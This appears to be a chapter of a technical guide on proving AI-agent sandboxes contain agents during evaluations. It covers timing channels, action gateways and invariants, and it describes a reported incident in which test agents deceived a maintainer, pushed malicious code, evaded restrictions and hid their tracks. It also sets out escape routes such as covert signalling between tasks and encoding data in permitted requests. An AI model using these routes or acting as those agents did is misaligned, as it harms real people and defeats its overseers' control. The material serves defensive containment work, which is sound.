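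An evaluator can also rely less on the kernel by putting each host in $A$, so that the egress check must pass using only controls outside the host. In the example environment, the route table passes because AWS enforces it outside the rented machine. Cilium's filters would fail because they run on the same machine as the agents, and an agent that controlled that machine could remove them. The agent could then reach the internet if there were a route to it, as there is for Hawk's ordinary sandboxes.

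Proofs may take less work as AI systems write more of them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. Delmas and colleagues had an AI coding assistant draft contracts for a date and time library, and Kani rejected three that didn't work. Such checks make it safer to accept an AI's help with a proof, but Kani can't check whether a contract that passes matches what the engineer intended. Someone still has to judge that and check the hardware assumptions.

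### Why proofs leave out timing

Programs on the same computer compete for its caches, memory and processor time, so one program's activity can slow another down. If one program can deliberately vary its activity and another can measure the delay, they have a *timing channel*, even if neither can read the other's memory.

A noninterference proof doesn't rule out timing channels if its model leaves out how long each step takes. Two states with the same visible contents count as identical even if the real machine takes longer to produce one of them. Adding time to the model would require a precise description of how the processor schedules work and what its caches hold at each moment. Manufacturers rarely publish this in full, and it changes with each new design. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, lists proofs of memory isolation for a model of virtual machines that includes caches,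 but proving that one program can't read another's memory doesn't prove that it can't affect the other's speed.

seL4 shows how a channel can remain even when the schedule is fixed. Each partition gets a set amount of time before the next one runs. The kernel can't switch partitions in the middle of some operations, though, so a system call near the end of one partition's turn can delay the start of the next. One remedy is to refuse system calls towards the end of each turn. This requires a reliable upper limit on how long a call can take, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues include such an analysis in their account of seL4's verification.

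Shared caches are harder to deal with. Murray and colleagues argue that ordinary modern hardware can't be made completely free of timing channels and that the realistic aim is to slow them down. How slow they need to be depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, an agent would need about two and a half years to send a 10-megabyte file, far too long for a ten-hour run, but only about five minutes to send a 40-character password (320 bits).

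*The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that AWS designs EC2 to limit how far customers share critical system resources. An evaluator's agents all belong to one customer, so this protection may not apply between them. Renting a separate physical machine for each sensitive test would provide that separation between tests.

### When two isolated tasks can signal each other

In its 2026 containment tests, OpenAI found flaws in virtual machines, as well as hidden ways for isolated agents to communicate. Such communication can undermine a network proof even if no agent leaves its sandbox.

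Suppose an evaluator runs two tasks on the same physical machine. Task 1 is offline and has access to confidential files, so its list of permitted destinations, $D_1$, contains only internal services. Task 2 has no confidential files, and its list, $D_2$, includes a public website. The solver checks each task separately and correctly returns "unsatisfiable" both times. If the first agent can signal the second through a timing channel, the confidential data can travel

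$$\text{task 1} \to \text{task 2} \to \text{public website}.$$

Task 1's data can then reach any destination in $D_1 \cup D_2$, although nobody approved that combination. Signals in the other direction could give the offline agent information from the web and spoil the test's result.

Checking both tasks in one query wouldn't help if the model contained no arrow between them. seL4's noninterference theorem is better here because it covers all partitions together and assumes they cooperate, but it still excludes timing. The engineer therefore has to add an arrow by hand wherever two tasks share hardware, unless there is good reason to think they can't signal each other. The check then fails for this pair, and the evaluator can fix the problem by moving task 2 to another physical machine.

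## When a test needs the internet: the UK AI Security Institute incident and verified action gateways

Moving task 2 to another machine keeps the confidential files away from the public website, but task 2 can still use the website. Some tests give agents far more access. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, and some agents targeted real people and organisations. The network was working as its owners intended, so an egress proof would not have revealed a problem.

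### What the agents did with permitted access

AISI was comparing a new *cyber range*, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the range. They had internet access so they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI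 found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Every run had the connection, so the runs show how often agents misused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These rates come from a single challenge, and the runs were not independent because some agents reused what others had left behind. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But AISI notes that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

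The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI was somewhat lucky that the agent used the anonymity network, which it did to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

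### From forbidden paths to permitted actions

AISI's agents could contact the public internet by design, so $D$ would have contained every public address and a solver would have returned "unsatisfiable" throughout the incident.

A shorter list might not have helped. Many security tools are on GitHub, so a list of download sites would probably have included it. Downloading a tool and proposing malicious code both send packets to the same site on the same port, so a network proof can't rule out one without ruling out the other.

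The evaluator therefore needs a property about actions. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the actions an agent takes, let $h_i$ be the record of everything that happened before $a_i$, and let $\Pi$ be the policy. The requirement is

$$\forall i:\quad \Pi(h_i, a_i).$$

In words: every action is one that the policy permits at that point.

This is much harder to specify than a list of addresses. The policy has to state what agents may do at each address, and the program that applies it has to read the agents' requests. These are usually encrypted, so agents have to hand them to that program instead of sending them straight to the website. Whoever writes the policy also needs to know what each request will cause the website to do, which the website's owner decides and can change. Some limits, such as a cap on downloads, depend on earlier actions. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on its purpose,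 which may not appear in the request.

### Whether a test needs the live internet

An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by keeping the test offline, but Irregular warns that this can make the test less realistic. The test is meant to reduce the risk of misuse after a model's release. If it makes the model look less capable than it is, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

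The argument is sound, but how much it justifies depends on what the agents need the internet for. AISI's agents needed it to get tools, which an evaluator can copy into the sandbox beforehand. This makes the test slightly easier, because someone has already chosen the tools. It also makes the test harder, because the agent can't look for a tool that nobody thought of, and impossible if that tool is essential.

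Real attackers also use the internet to research and deceive people. An evaluator can't let an agent do that to strangers, so the targets have to be simulated or volunteers, and a live connection adds little to this part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar attacks in a simulated re-creation of the incident. AISI has since used simulations to test newer models, and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

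When a model in a simulation reasons that its targets are simulated, it is right, so the evaluator can't easily tell whether it would have spared real ones. But Mythos 5 reasoned the same way during the real incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. They also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

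Unlike OpenAI, which has moved its frontier training and evaluation offline, AISI has kept the option of internet access but made it harder to get. It paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after the incident, and on 1 October AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work. With support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it had made the three changes it promised in August:

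- *Internet access.* AISI added fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges, which its other evaluations already had. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test.
- *Monitoring.* New monitors watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
- *Test design.* Designers now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

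OpenAI said it would also assess outside testers' requests to enable internet access for its models, according to CyberScoop.

Live access seems easiest to justify when a test needs information newer than any stored copy. Even then, the agent usually only needs to read. A test that requires agents to post code or send messages to real people is much harder to justify and to write a policy for.

### Containment verification

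An *action gateway* is a program that carries out an agent's requests, so the agent never contacts the outside world directly. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is one example. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a similar result about an *agentic framework*, the software that turns a model's output into actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

The verified framework PocketFlow has a *typed action interface*, which accepts only values of a fixed type called Action. There are four kinds of action. If "create an account" isn't one of them, the model cannot request it through the framework, however it phrases its output.

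The proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any value of type Action. Verification researchers call this *havoc*. The verifier, Dafny, therefore has to show that the framework behaves safely for every action the model could return.

The policy is a condition $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ on each step, where $s$ is the state before the step, $a$ is the model's action, $e$ is the effect that the framework produces and $s'$ is the state afterwards. If the framework rejects an action, $e$ is "no effect". The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, an abstract one that is easy to reason about and a detailed one that is closer to the running program. It has three parts:

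1. The abstract version satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. The two versions start in matching states, and every step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract version with the same action.
3. Whenever two steps match and the abstract one satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one.

By part 2, the abstract version can follow the detailed one step by step through any sequence of actions the model might choose. All of the abstract version's steps are safe by part 1, so by part 3 the detailed version's steps are safe too.

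Moon and Varshney proved that the PocketFlow framework reads only files inside a chosen workspace, calls only approved tools and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny translates the verified program into Python. When they tested the Python version with both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted effects.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, so a specification could merely restate the code. To prevent this, the model that writes the safety property doesn't see the code. Before the final proof attempt, each specification also has to be valid Dafny, fail verification when the program removes the main parts of its proof, and fail verification when another model adds a plausible mistake to the proof. In four runs on two small agent programs, every specification passed these checks and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each part.

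This is a small demonstration. Moon and Varshney describe PocketFlow as deliberately minimal and say the next test is whether the method works for larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

### Why the result doesn't depend on the agent's capability

The theorem covers every sequence of actions, including any that a much more capable model would choose, because that model would still be limited to the same four kinds of action. The proof, like an egress proof, therefore doesn't need to be repeated for each new model.

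But capability still matters outside the interface. A more capable agent is more likely to find a flaw in the Python software that runs the framework or in the code that converts its output into an Action, and the theorem covers neither. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that an agent can defeat a verified layer, but only through differences between the specification and the running program or through gaps in the specification.

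Their comparison with other methods is less convincing. They rank sandboxing as an "empirical" safeguard and containment verification as a "universal" one, which is fair for a sandbox that has only been tested. But like containment verification, an egress proof is universal, since it covers every packet in its model, and it depends on unproved software underneath. The main difference is that an egress proof describes packets, while containment verification describes actions.

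### A policy over a sequence of actions

Suppose a test in the example environment needs the latest versions of 200 public security tools, and its task files include confidential details of a client's network. The evaluator installs an action gateway that accepts two kinds of request: $\mathrm{read}(f)$ for the task file $f$, and $\mathrm{fetch}(k)$ for tool number $k$ from the catalogue. Under the policy, an agent may download at most 50 tools, and none after it has read a confidential file.

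The gateway keeps a counter $n$, which starts at 0, and a flag $c$, which starts as false. It follows these rules:

| Request | When the gateway carries it out | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{read}(f)$ | Always | $c$ becomes true if $f$ is confidential |
| $\mathrm{fetch}(k)$ | Only if $c$ is false and $n < 50$ | $n$ goes up by 1 |

Let $h$ be the record of everything the gateway has done, and let $P(h)$ mean that $h$ obeys the policy. Assuming only that $P(h)$ holds before a request, the verifier cannot prove that it holds afterwards, because it must check every state in which $P(h)$ holds. In one such state, $h$ contains a confidential read but $c$ is still false, so a download would break the policy. The gateway can never reach that state, but $P(h)$ alone doesn't rule it out.

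The solution is to prove a stronger statement, called an *invariant*:

$$I:\quad P(h) \;\wedge\; n = \mathrm{downloads}(h) \;\wedge\; \bigl(\neg c \Rightarrow h \text{ has no confidential read}\bigr).$$

$I$ holds at the start, when $h$ is empty. Each possible request then preserves it:

- Reading an ordinary file adds neither a download nor a confidential read.
- Reading a confidential file makes $c$ true, so the last part of $I$ no longer requires anything. It adds no download, so $P(h)$ still holds.
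- A successful download happens only when $c$ is false, so $h$ has no confidential read before it. It also happens only when $n < 50$, so the total is at most 50.
- A refused download changes nothing.

Therefore, $I$ and the policy hold after any number of requests in any order. As with Kani's loop contracts, the verifier only has to check one general step.

Suppose a developer adds a request that reads a whole folder, but forgets to make it update $c$. The proof fails, because an agent could read a folder containing a confidential file while $c$ stayed false, and then download a tool. A tester who only tried reading files one at a time would miss this.

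Even the correct policy lets out a little information. Each download is a choice among 200 tools, so someone who could watch the requests arrive might decode a message from them. Fifty choices can carry about

$$50 \times \log_2 200 \approx 382 \text{ bits},$$

which is enough for the 40-character password in the earlier example. The policy prevents an agent from sending confidential files this way, but not a password that someone left in an ordinary file.

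The evaluator could remove this channel by having the gateway download all 200 tools every hour, whatever the agent asks for. The gateway would then be a package mirror supplied by an import server. A policy this narrow is easy to prove, but it gives up most of what a live connection offers. Letting the agent search the web freely makes the test more realistic, but its search terms can carry far more than 382 bits.

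### Whether the gateway can be the only way out

The gateway in this example sets $c$ only if it detects the agent reading a confidential file. In the original environment, agents read task files through the storage endpoint. If the evaluator left that connection open, an agent could read a confidential file there and then download tools through the gateway, because $c$ would still be false. This would violate the policy even though the proof about the gateway was correct.

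Moon and Varshney call the missing assumption *effect exclusivity*. It requires that every outside effect the agent can cause pass through the typed interface. They assume this rather than prove it, and recommend combining their method with a sandbox. They also warn that if the interface includes a general command line, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that command line. Cybersecurity agents need a general command line, so for these tests the sandbox has to provide the limits.

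Network proofs can establish much of this. If $g$ is the action gateway, the evaluator can check the egress property with

$$D = \{g\}.$$

The evaluator can remove all four members of the example environment's $D$. The action gateway replaces the package mirror and the storage endpoint. The agent program moves outside the sandbox, as in AISI's Inspect, so the sandbox no longer needs the model gateway. If the containers use a fixed address for $g$, they don't need name lookups, so DNS Firewall can block every name. (The resolver stays reachable but then refuses every query.) The agent can run any command inside the sandbox, and the only permitted way to affect anything outside is to send $g$ a typed request.

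Other parts of the assumption need different evidence. An access policy check can show that the containers have no credentials of their own. Proofs about hypervisors can support the claim that the agent stays in its virtual machine, at least for the operations they cover. Those proofs don't rule out timing channels, and Moon and Varshney's model also leaves out timing.

The weakest part is probably the gateway itself. It has to read whatever the agent sends, and it needs internet access to fetch the tools, so the graph contains the path

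$$\text{agents} \to g \to \text{internet}.$$

An agent that took over the gateway could ignore its rules, so the check for $k = 1$ fails. A Dafny proof of the gateway's rules makes mistakes in those rules much less likely, but it doesn't cover the Python software that runs them. The evaluator should therefore route the gateway's traffic through a separate proxy that allows only downloads from the approved sites, so that an agent would have to compromise both the gateway and the proxy.

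The program that runs outside the sandbox needs the same scrutiny, and so do the people who act on what the agent writes. If an agent recommends in its final report that staff install a program, and someone installs it on an office computer, the agent has affected the outside world without sending the gateway a request.

### When a permitted action does harm

A gateway that allowed only downloads would have blocked the most serious behaviour in AISI's incident, because agents couldn't have created accounts, proposed code or sent messages. The difficult cases are tests that need some of those actions.

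A test of whether agents can repair faults in real open-source software would need a gateway action such as $\mathrm{propose}(\text{project}, \text{code})$. A policy can restrict which projects an agent may contact and how many proposals it may send. But malicious code and a useful repair are values of the same type, so these restrictions cannot distinguish them. A filter could reject code that contains known malicious patterns, but an agent could write malicious code that matches none of them. Even read-only services have a similar problem, since AISI found that agents could put sensitive information into requests to services they were allowed to use.

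Moon and Varshney reply that their method excludes such harms by design. It covers rules about actions and their arguments, and leaves properties such as truthfulness and deception to methods that examine the model's output. This division is reasonable as long as nobody describes the whole system as verified. But the methods that examine output are weaker than theirs. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could be harder to monitor.

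The evaluator can ask a person to approve each proposal, and a proof can guarantee that the gateway never skips this step. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the events in the gateway's record, the rule is

$$\forall j, x:\quad e_j = \mathrm{publish}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i < j:\ e_i = \mathrm{approve}(x).$$

Because both events refer to the same $x$, an agent can't get harmless code approved and then publish something else. The agent also must not be able to create approvals, so reviewers need a connection to the gateway that the sandbox can't use. The proof doesn't show that the reviewer understood the code. A reviewer who checks hundreds of proposals a day will probably miss things, and an agent can try to deceive a reviewer as AISI's agent tried to deceive a maintainer.

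The harm a message does also depends on who receives it. The same text might fool one reader and not another, and the gateway has no model of what recipients know or believe. Recipients can also be AI systems, and AISI's agent planted instructions where it expected such systems to find and follow them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by limiting recipients to a list of volunteers who know about the test and use isolated machines. The gateway can enforce that list exactly, but volunteers who expect to be deceived may be harder to fool than ordinary people.

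### When the rule doesn't match the intent

AISI meant its agents to attack only the simulated range. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it didn't explain how agents could use the internet. If $S$ is the set of in-scope addresses and $O$ the set of addresses explicitly out of scope, the prompt left open what agents could do at

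$$\{d : d \notin S \;\wedge\; d \notin O\},$$

which includes almost the whole public internet. Someone writing a gateway policy would have had to resolve this. Forbidding only $O$ would have allowed the attacks on real people, and permitting only $S$ would have blocked the tools. The policy AISI seems to have wanted is that agents may do anything within $S$ and only download from elsewhere.

Clearer instructions might have helped, but a gateway can enforce a limit even if the model ignores it.

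A written policy can still fail to express what its author meant. Moon and Varshney found an example in their own experiments, where the safety-rule template they gave their AI models had no field for one program's sensitive action. When the model writing the rules could see the program's code, it identified the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. The rule required everything recorded in that field to be permitted, which is always true of an empty field. Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed, although nothing restricted the sensitive action.

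Hiding the code avoided this particular failure, because the model then had to use the nearest field to represent the action. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that every safety rule applies to at least one thing the program can do. They argue that a typed interface is visible, so people can examine and dispute what it lets agents do, which they can't easily do with a model's training.

Before a test, an evaluator can list some actions that must fail, such as creating an account or contacting a stranger, and others that must succeed, such as downloading a required tool. If the policy permits anything on the first list or refuses anything on the second, it needs correcting before anyone tries to prove that the gateway enforces it.
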